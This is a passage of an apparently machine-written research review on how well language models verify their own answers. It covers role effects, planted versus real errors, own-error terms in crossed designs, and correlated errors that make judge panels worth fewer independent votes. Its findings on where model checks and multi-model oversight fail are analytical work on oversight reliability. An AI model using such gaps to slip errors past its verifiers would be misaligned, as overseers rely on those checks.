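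This is hard to reconcile with the two earlier experiments, in which the model did not mention errors in its own turn that it had not written. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate one particular patch, so it did not have to interrupt itself or work out which of its thoughts to reject. If so, much of the role effect in the earlier experiments comes from the model not bringing up the error, and asking directly for a verdict would remove that part. The model's leniency toward its own work would remain, but a test with other models' patches would miss it.

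### Planted errors and real ones

An experimenter who plants an error knows exactly where it is and can make sure that the model is able to correct it. Planted errors are therefore good for showing that a role effect exists, but they are unrepresentative, since a model's real errors are the ones that its knowledge and habits failed to prevent. Models can also sometimes tell inserted text from their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, disowned 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, and never disowned text it had written itself. It might likewise reject a planted error that it would have accepted if it had made the error itself.

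Tsui also tested real errors, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tsui took wrong answers that each model had given without correcting itself and showed them to the same model as someone else's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the question set.

Qwen2.5-7B corrected 90% of the planted school errors and 58% of the harder planted ones when they appeared in the user's message. But when Tsui presented the model's real errors the same way, it corrected only 6% of them, on a collection of mathematics problems that ran up to Olympiad level. Difficulty explains only part of this gap, because the model still corrected just 12.5% of 64 errors when the two hardest groups of problems were excluded.

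Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model was capable of correcting, because a model might miss such an error in a user message as well as in its own turn. But the figure could overestimate the effect of the role. Presenting the answer again gives the model another attempt at the problem, and some of those attempts would probably have succeeded regardless of the label.

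The other 89% to 96% of the errors are ambiguous. If a model makes 100 errors and corrects 8 of them when they appear as someone else's, the remaining 92 may include blind spots peculiar to the model, mistakes that most models make and errors that are hard for any verifier. The model may also have noticed that something was wrong but failed to find the right answer, which Tsui's scoring would count as a miss. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error and correcting it as separate abilities for this reason, and a verifier only needs to detect it. Moving these errors into a user message was not enough to get them corrected, but the experiment can't show how many of them are blind spots.

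Models did much better in an older study of real errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false explanation. When the models considered those false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For example, a model might say that 97 is not a prime number and justify this by claiming that 7 × 13 is 97, but answer 91 when asked only about the multiplication. It can multiply the numbers correctly, but its first wrong answer led it to make the second mistake.

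Zhang and colleagues chose their questions to provoke this kind of mistake, so their figures of 67% and 87% are no more typical of errors in general than Tsui's are. Their models also judged the claim without the earlier answer in context, which removed both the role label and the pressure to justify that answer. The two studies suggest that the benefit of moving an error depends heavily on how it arose. A model can often recognise a false claim that it made to defend an earlier answer, but it will have more trouble with a mistake that it would make again from scratch.

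### What a new session can change

The easiest way to remove the assistant label from an answer is to paste the answer into a new session. This also removes the plans, arguments and earlier drafts that led to the answer. If these made the model accept its error, the model has a better chance of catching it there.

The direct evidence that reviewing in a new session helps is weak. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in code and writing, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the old session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the old session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the new session. The new session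 did better than that single review in the first run (37.2% against 25.7%) and worse in the second (25.0% against 28.6%). Song left out the third run of the single old-session review because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. The remaining records don't include the model's raw output either, so even the clearer difference, between the new session and the second review in the old one, needs replication.

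A new session also doesn't change what the model has learned. The model will probably correct 5 × 16 = 96 when it is pasted into a new session, where nothing marks the error as the model's own. But a model that has wrongly learned that 1900 was a leap year will approve its wrong date calculations there too. If a model accepts an error both in its own turn and in a new session, the assistant label can't be the whole explanation.

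## The view that some models' errors are simply harder to catch, and how to test it

A model may catch few of its own errors because they are hard for anyone to catch. Strong models seldom get easy steps wrong, so their mistakes tend to be subtle, such as leaving out one case in a proof. If almost any verifier would miss such an error, the model that made it will probably miss it too, even if it has no special blind spot for its own mistakes.

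Moving a subtle error into a new session wouldn't help a model catch it, so this explanation is easy to tell from a role effect. Telling it from a shared blind spot requires testing other models on the same errors. If subtlety is the cause, an equally capable model from another family should miss the errors about as often as the model that made them.

### Gemini's errors in Olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* allows a small test of that prediction. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent math competition problems, and human experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. The three models then judged the steps. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models', which the paper connects with earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its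 own, and Claude's errors were the easiest to catch for all three models, including Claude.

GPT-5's results make it more likely that Gemini's mistakes are hard to catch, whereas Gemini's results alone would have suggested that it overlooks its own mistakes. Gemini could still have extra trouble with its own mistakes. If so, it would fall further behind GPT-5 on Gemini's solutions than on other models' solutions. Across all the solutions, each of the two caught 79% of the wrong steps. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's. That need not be self-preference, since a model presumably understands its own correct steps.

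These rates are less stable than the number of steps suggests because of how the experts marked the steps. They counted a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, even when it followed correctly from that mistake. A verifier that misses one early mistake can therefore also fail to flag the later steps that build on it, so a few such mistakes could change a model's rate substantially.

The models also made their errors on different problems. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct, so its errors cover nearly the whole set, including the easy problems. GPT-5 and Gemini presumably made mistakes more often on the hard problems, where an error may be difficult to spot whichever model makes it.

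### Stronger generators, subtler errors

An experimenter can remove that difference by comparing errors on the same problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues did this in *Variation in Verification* (2025) with 15 models, from one with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model judged all 15 models' answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. To measure how easy the errors were to catch, they kept only the problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each model.

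Verifiers accepted more of the errors made by stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Because Qwen3-32B belongs to the verifier's own family, a shared blind spot could explain these two figures equally well. But nearly all the verifiers, which came from five families, showed the same pattern, so family resemblance can't be the main cause. The pattern also held with two other verification prompts and with verifiers that reason at length.

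In one of the paper's examples, a weak model's error is easy to catch because the model contradicts itself. The problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A verifier can catch this contradiction without knowing that the right answer is 13/18. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction to find.

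To check this explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These surface errors were rarer in wrong answers from stronger generators. Problem difficulty made no consistent difference to how many wrong answers the ordinary verifiers caught, but verifiers rejected right answers more often on hard problems. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time.

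That last figure supports the idea that verifiers partly work by solving the problem again. But a subtle error in the solution being checked can still mislead a verifier that knows how to solve the problem. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both gave the right answer nearly every time, yet their accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten percentage points. If both had simply solved each problem again and compared answers, both would have been almost perfect verifiers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some models fail to notice an advanced mistake in an argument that otherwise looks sound.

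Using a stronger verifier helped least with answers from strong generators, whose errors were harder to catch. On those answers, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o made little difference, and filtering with either one raised accuracy by at most about ten points. Both verifiers are old models by now, and one far stronger than the generator might do better. Weaker generators' errors were easier to filter out. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points before filtering, and filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut the lead to 2.5 points.

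These results establish that some generators' errors get past most verifiers, but they don't quite show that the errors are subtle. Many verifiers might accept a wrong answer because they would have given it themselves. A generator that makes very common mistakes would then look like one whose mistakes are hard to see.

### Gemma's own answers and GPT-4o's foils

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compared how a model judges its own wrong answers with how it judges wrong answers written by another model. Gemma 3 27B answered 1,929 trivia questions and judged its own answer to each, along with three wrong answers, or foils, that GPT-4o had written for the same question. The hard foil was a plausible alternative close to the right answer, the easy foil was on the right topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated foil was on a different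 subject. The prompt called every answer "the candidate's answer", so Gemma wasn't told which ones were its own.

The paper measures how well Gemma told right answers from wrong ones with a quantity called sensitivity, or *d*′ ("d-prime"). With *T* and *F* again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts,

*d*′ = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, *z* is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for about 98%. A verifier that accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of 2. So does a much more lenient one that accepts 98% and 50%. A verifier that accepts both kinds equally often has a *d*′ of 0, however strict it is. The measure is useful here because it separates the ability to tell answers apart from the general inclination to say yes.

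| Wrong answers that Gemma judged | Share accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Hard foils | 31% | 2.57 |
| Easy foils | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated foils | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout, so the differences in *d*′ come mostly from how often it accepted wrong ones. A caption in the paper describes Gemma's strong tendency to approve as specific to its own answers, while the text attributes it to how hard the answers are to evaluate. The tendency declined steadily from hard foils to unrelated ones, which favours the text's explanation, because GPT-4o wrote all of those foils and only their plausibility changed.

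Gemma may accept its own errors more often than the hard foils simply because its errors all come from questions it got wrong, while the foils cover every question, including the many it could answer. Suppose it could answer about three quarters of the questions, as it did on a larger set of trivia questions in the same study, and that it accepts 59% of plausible wrong answers to questions it can't answer, whoever wrote them, and 22% of those to questions it can. It would then accept 31% of the hard foils overall, which matches the observed rate, with no own-error effect.

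A fairer comparison would use only the questions that Gemma got wrong. Even then, the foils might be easier for Gemma to reject than its own answers, which are the ones it rated most likely. GPT-4o wrote the foils without any information about which wrong answers Gemma would rate as likely. It would be better to use wrong answers that other models gave to the same questions when asked for the correct answer.

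### Separating the verifier, the generator and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues had one verifier, so they could not compare Gemma's leniency toward its own errors with another model's leniency toward the same errors. With several verifiers and several generators, an experimenter can describe the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer with the formula

logit P(accept) = verifier term + generator term + own-error term.

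The verifier term is higher for a lenient verifier, and the generator term is higher for a generator whose errors are hard to catch. The own-error term applies only when the verifier and generator are the same model. The logit of a probability *P* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). Because the terms add on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the odds of acceptance by some factor.

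Suppose a strong model accepts 20% of a weak model's errors, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the odds of acceptance are four times as high for the strong model's errors, because they are harder to catch, and three times as high when the weak model is the verifier, because it is more lenient. Without any own-error effect, the false acceptance rates would be as follows.

| Verifier | Weak model's errors | Strong model's errors |
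|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20% | 50% |
| Weak model | 43% | 75% |

An experimenter who tested only the strong model would find that it accepts 50% of its own errors and 20% of the other model's, and might well report a blind spot for its own errors. But the weak model also accepts more of the strong model's errors than of its own. If models also had double the odds of accepting an error when it was their own, the strong model would accept 67% of its own errors and the weak model 60%, while the rates for each other's errors would stay the same.

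We can recover this effect from the four rates by multiplying the odds in the two cases where a model judges itself, then dividing by the product of the odds in the two cases where it judges the other. With the doubling, this gives (2 × 1.5) / (0.25 × 3) = 4. The leniency and hard-error factors cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The own-error factor appears twice in the numerator, so 4 is its square and the factor is 2.

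With only two models, the experimenter has to assume that the own-error effect is equally strong in both, and has no data left to check the formula. With three or more, each model can have its own term for the effect. Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to the judgments of six verifiers.

The formula also assumes that a generator's errors are harder to the same degree for every verifier. If both models instead accepted 75% of the strong model's errors, while the rates for the weak model's errors stayed at 20% and 43%, the formula would give an own-error factor of 1.7 even though authorship made no difference. This is a real concern because Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers narrowed as the generators became stronger. Researchers who test many models can look for this pattern and adjust for it.

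### What each design leaves open

Most studies of self-verification use simpler designs than a full crossed design, often because they are cheaper. The table lists the common designs and what each leaves unclear.

| Design | Who judges what | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking only | Each model judges its own errors | Whether misses come from leniency, hard errors or an own-error effect |
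| One verifier | One model judges its own errors and other models' | Whether its own errors are harder for every verifier |
| One generator | Several models judge one model's errors | Whether that model is lenient toward everyone |
| Fixed benchmark pool | Many models judge the same collection of errors | How most of them treat their own errors, since they wrote none of the answers |
| Planted errors | Models judge errors that an experimenter inserted | Whether they would catch the errors they really make |
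| Full crossed design | Every model judges every model's errors | Whether a model misses its own errors or just can't judge those questions |

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, each model checked only its own answers. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its 168 wrong answers to school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Chat flagged 57% of its 30, and Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its 148. The experiment used only wrong answers, so GPT-3.5 may tend to flag any answer, right or wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku may tend to approve any answer.

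The same paper proposes an "error depth hypothesis", which says that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors that are harder to correct. Its main evidence is that DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected only 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 27% and Claude 29%. But with only 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two rates. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, and a model that misunderstands a problem may not be able to tell that it has. The hypothesis may well be right, but the experiments by Zhou and colleagues are better evidence for it.

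When several verifiers judge solutions from a single generator, differences in leniency can distort the results. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps from every generator and caught 44% of all the wrong steps, compared with 79% for GPT-5. If the models had judged only Claude's solutions, Claude would probably have seemed especially bad at catching its own mistakes.

A fixed pool of solutions is good for comparing verifiers. Most of the 29 verifiers tested in *Hard2Verify* had written none of the solutions, and the weaker ones accepted nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90% of the wrong steps. But a ranking on one pool may not hold on another. When asked to find the first error in a solution, the same Llama model scored 58.0 out of 100 on ProcessBench, an older collection with easier problems and solutions from weaker models, but only 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. A developer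 who chose it for its ProcessBench score would have greatly overestimated how well it checks the work of stronger models.

When errors are planted, the result also depends on which errors the experimenter chose. Gemma wrongly accepted between 2% and 31% of the foils, depending on which kind of foil GPT-4o had tried to write. *Hard2Verify* avoids this problem by using only errors the models made as they wrote. For an earlier benchmark, PRMBench, a language model instead inserted errors into correct solutions.

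Even a full crossed design can have the problem that affected the comparison between Gemma's own answers and the foils, because a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong. The remedy is to compare wrong answers to the same question, as Roytburg and colleagues did for self-preference. Zhou and colleagues came close by keeping only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, although a model can get a problem wrong once and still solve it most of the time. Their grid of 15 verifiers and 15 generators would have been well suited to estimating an own-error term, but they didn't estimate one.

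### Two coding models that review each other

The smallest possible crossed design has two models. In the one Xiang and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote a draft program for each of 116 tasks, then reviewed both sets of drafts without running them. Claude's drafts failed the hidden tests on 10 tasks and Codex's failed on 33. The table shows how many of these failed drafts passed after the review.

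| Reviewer | Claude's 10 failed drafts | Codex's 33 failed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 fixed (30%) | 26 fixed (79%) |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 fixed (30%) | 21 fixed (64%) |

Claude's 10 failed drafts seem to have been hard for both models, since Claude and Codex each fixed only 3 of them. Claude's results alone look like a serious blind spot because it fixed 79% of Codex's failed drafts, but Codex also did better on its own failed drafts than on Claude's.

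The own-error effect can be estimated from these published counts in the same way as in the made-up example, though Xiang and colleagues did not do this themselves. Here the odds are those of fixing a draft, so a blind spot would give a result below 1. The calculation is

(3/7 × 21/12) / (26/7 × 3/7) = 0.47.

The rough 95% interval around this odds ratio runs from 0.05 to 4.3. Since the ratio counts the own-error factor twice, the factor is its square root, about 0.69, with an interval from 0.23 to 2.1. By this estimate, having written a draft lowers a model's odds of fixing it by about 31%, but the counts are also compatible with a reduction of three quarters or a doubling. Ten failed Claude drafts are too few to show which is right. If the estimate stayed the same, it would take around 1,000 tasks for the interval to exclude 1, the value for no effect.

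The interval treats the four counts as independent, even though both models reviewed the same drafts. An analysis that matched the reviews draft by draft might give a narrower interval. Codex and Claude each fixed three of Claude's drafts. The published comparisons between conditions imply that at least one draft was fixed by both models, but don't show whether all three were the same.

A reviewer may notice that a draft is wrong but be unable to fix it, or may fix it without finding the bug, by ignoring the draft and writing a new program. Claude's first drafts failed on only 10 of the 116 tasks, so Claude must have solved at least 23 of the 33 tasks that Codex failed. Replacing Codex's failed drafts with its own would have fixed at least 70% of them, close to the 79% it achieved. Rewriting its own failed drafts would have meant retrying tasks it had just failed. The gap between 30% and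 79% may therefore reflect which tasks Claude can solve more than which errors it notices.

The instructions made this kind of rewriting more likely, because the reviewer had to return a complete program every time. Codex turned 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts into failing ones, in one case by replacing a sound method with one that didn't work, while Claude broke only 3 of them. One of Claude's 26 fixes to Codex's drafts only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program. Asking each reviewer for a verdict before asking for a program would have given better evidence about verification.

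### Errors that a model corrects before anyone sees them

Xiang and colleagues suggest another reason why Claude fixed so few of its own drafts. While writing the program, Claude may already have caught most of the errors that a careful reader could find. Claude took 86 seconds per task on average and Codex took 39, which is consistent with more checking, although Claude could have used the extra time in other ways.

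This selection problem affects every test that uses on-policy candidates. Suppose a model makes 100 errors while solving a set of problems and corrects 60 of them before it finishes. Its final answers contain only the other 40, which it has already missed once. If it then catches 4 of those as a verifier, its catch rate is 10%, even though it has caught 64 of its original 100 errors.

Suppose a second model makes 100 errors of the same kinds but never checks its work, so all 100 end up in its answers. As verifier, the first model would catch 64% of these errors but only 10% of those left in its own answers, even though it is equally good at catching both models' errors. An experimenter who saw only the finished answers would conclude that the first model, which is the better self-checker, could barely detect its own mistakes.

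A crossed design removes only part of this distortion. If the 40 remaining errors are hard for every verifier, other models will miss them too, and the generator term will account for the difference. But the first model's checking removed the errors that that model can catch, and another verifier may have different strengths. If the second model also catches 64% of errors, but not the same ones, it would find about 26 of the remaining 40, compared with 4 for the first model. The crossed design would then show a large own-error effect caused entirely by the first model's checking of its own work.

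Whether that counts as a blind spot depends on the purpose. The effect is real for a company that wants to check finished answers, because the second model would find 26 errors where the first would find 4. But the 10% is misleading as a measure of whether a model can catch its own mistakes, since the model caught most of them before it answered. For the same reason, a newer model could catch a smaller share of the errors left in its own answers than its predecessor did and still be the better checker, if it corrects more errors unprompted before it answers.

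Planted errors avoid this selection because the experimenter inserts them after the model has finished checking. This is one more reason a model might catch more planted errors than real ones. To measure the selection, an experimenter could count the mistakes a model makes and then corrects in its written reasoning, or compare how well it verifies answers it gave with and without reasoning first.

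The experiment with Gemma comes close to the second condition. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to answer without reasoning, and most of its answers were about a word long, so it had little room to correct itself along the way. It still accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, so selection of this kind can't account for most of those misses. Gemma probably missed many of these errors because it lacked the relevant knowledge, which left it little basis for judging any answer.

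## The view that different models share many of the same mistakes

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text and by similar methods, so models from different companies may have learned the same false beliefs. On this view, if a model can't catch its own errors, having another company's model check its answers provides less independence than one might expect.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

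Decades before language models existed, software engineers debated whether separately written programs would make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if the outputs differed by too much. Each program checked the other much as a verifier checks an answer by solving the problem again. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

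*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before being run on a million more. Six versions never failed on the million inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

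Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes individual slips but leaves the common misconceptions, much as a model that checks its own answers is left with the errors it missed. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper tested one application and concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts.

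In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

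Nearly all of this seems to come from one mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs, including some in each of the three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all.

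Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Most of that improvement came from outvoting failures that few programs shared. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the 387. The shared mistake accounts for another 157, and for almost all of the 131 that remained after voting. Voting barely helped with it because 37.5% of the programs had the mistake, and in 31% of the groups at least two of the three did.

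A broader experiment suggests that using different models makes failures somewhat more independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. They measured the benefit of voting among the programs as a share of the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. That share was 44% for groups of programs from different models, compared with 27% for three programs from a single model and 24% for five. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference. The calculation treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from difficult tests rather than a misconception that the models share.

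### The same wrong answer

Two models can get the same question wrong without making the same mistake. If one model misdates a bridge's opening to 1931, a second model that also dates it to 1931 will approve that answer, but a third that wrongly dates it to 1903 will reject it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the companies had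 disclosed no connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline because question writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer added only about 2 points to the agreement rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average models did. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5. Choosing a verifier from another company therefore removes one source of agreement, but agreement still rises when both models are strong.

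When the paper graded models against another model's answers, shared mistakes inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the grading model. Stronger models scored too low because they got no credit for correct answers to questions that the grading model got wrong. A model that is shown each answer and prompted to check it might grade more accurately.

Some of the answers that models agree on are correct but marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. Every model chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. A verifier that approved those answers would have been right, and as models improve, such questions will account for a larger share of the answers still marked wrong.

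### Agreement corrected for accuracy

Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about whether they think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

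For two models with accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂ on questions with *m* options, the expected agreement is

*A*₁*A*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/(*m* − 1).

The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

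Suppose that two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, with the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10, they agree on 76 questions and their CAPA is 0.31. Now suppose that a second pair has the same accuracy, but both models are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, as independence would predict. If they also choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, their CAPA is 0.03. The measure in *Correlated Errors* would be 60% for both pairs, because it does not depend on how often both models are wrong on the same question.

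CAPA corrects for overall accuracy but not for question difficulty, so two models that struggle with the same hard questions will look similar even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They also found that similarity rose with capability across 130 models, even when they compared each model only with models from other developers. They attribute little of that rise to difficulty, but they ran no experiment that could identify its cause.

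In their experiment most relevant to verification, nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since the models that resembled a good judge were often good themselves. But correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

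This is evidence that verifiers are more lenient toward answers from models similar to them, but it has two limitations. The scores combine right and wrong answers, so they don't give a false acceptance rate. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in a similar style, and a judge might reward the style itself.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A common response to the weakness of a single verifier is to ask several and take a vote. If their errors overlap, the panel carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges:

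effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together.

The formula is based on how much the panel's average error varies from item to item. Averaging *k* independent judges divides the variance of a single judge's error by *k*. If the judges' errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, because errors that occur together don't cancel out. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance.

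*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. At this correlation, adding more models could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94% by voting.

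On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. But Kohli identified that judge from its results on the same items, and someone who had to choose in advance might not have picked it. The labels may also inflate the correlation between the models' errors. Where people disagree about what a sentence implies, nine models that all apply a slightly different standard from the majority's will be marked wrong on the same items.

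A panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) looks better at first. Its ten judges were five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two different prompts. They chose the better of two responses, and with an average correlation of 0.206 they were worth 3.51 independent judges. The paper also tested newer commercial models. The table compares several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses, so the ten judges' figures there differ slightly from those on the full set.

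| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number gave the best verdicts. A weak judge makes many haphazard errors that don't correlate with other judges' errors, so a low correlation can indicate poor judges. The effective number measures how much a panel adds to one of its typical members, not how good that member is.

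Still, the third row suggests that a rival company's model may not make independent errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error together at 7.7 times the rate that independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between commercial models from different companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a commercial model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adjusting for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair barely changed the correlation among commercial models. This would fit with strong models sharing mistakes that weak ones don't make, but doubtful labels could produce the same result, because three good judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

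### Three verifiers with different mistakes

The best evidence against this view comes from a task much closer to ordinary verification. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models a long research report or a record of a coding agent's work and asked whether it met one specific requirement. Human annotators had labelled all 2,458 cases. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average for the research reports and 20.6% for the coding records. The paper concludes that the errors depend more on the verifier than on the difficulty of the requirement. Tan and colleagues similarly found a 9.6% overlap between two models' self-consistent errors.

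An overlap of 16% is high for accurate models, whose errors would hardly overlap by chance. If the figure is the number of errors two models share divided by the number that either makes, and the models' error rates are roughly what their accuracy scores imply, independent verifiers would overlap by about 4% on the research reports and 7% on the coding records. The observed figures are three to four times as high, which corresponds to error correlations of a little over 0.2. By the formula for panels, the three models together would be equivalent to about two independent verifiers.

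The 0.56 correlation for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 corresponds to an overlap of about 42% under the same conversion. The two studies' results therefore differ, but by less than their headline figures suggest. Some of the difference may arise because a preference between two responses is partly a matter of taste, while a requirement is either met or not.

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from measuring different things.

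| What two models share | Where it was measured | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A failed item | Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues | Whether the models made the same mistake |
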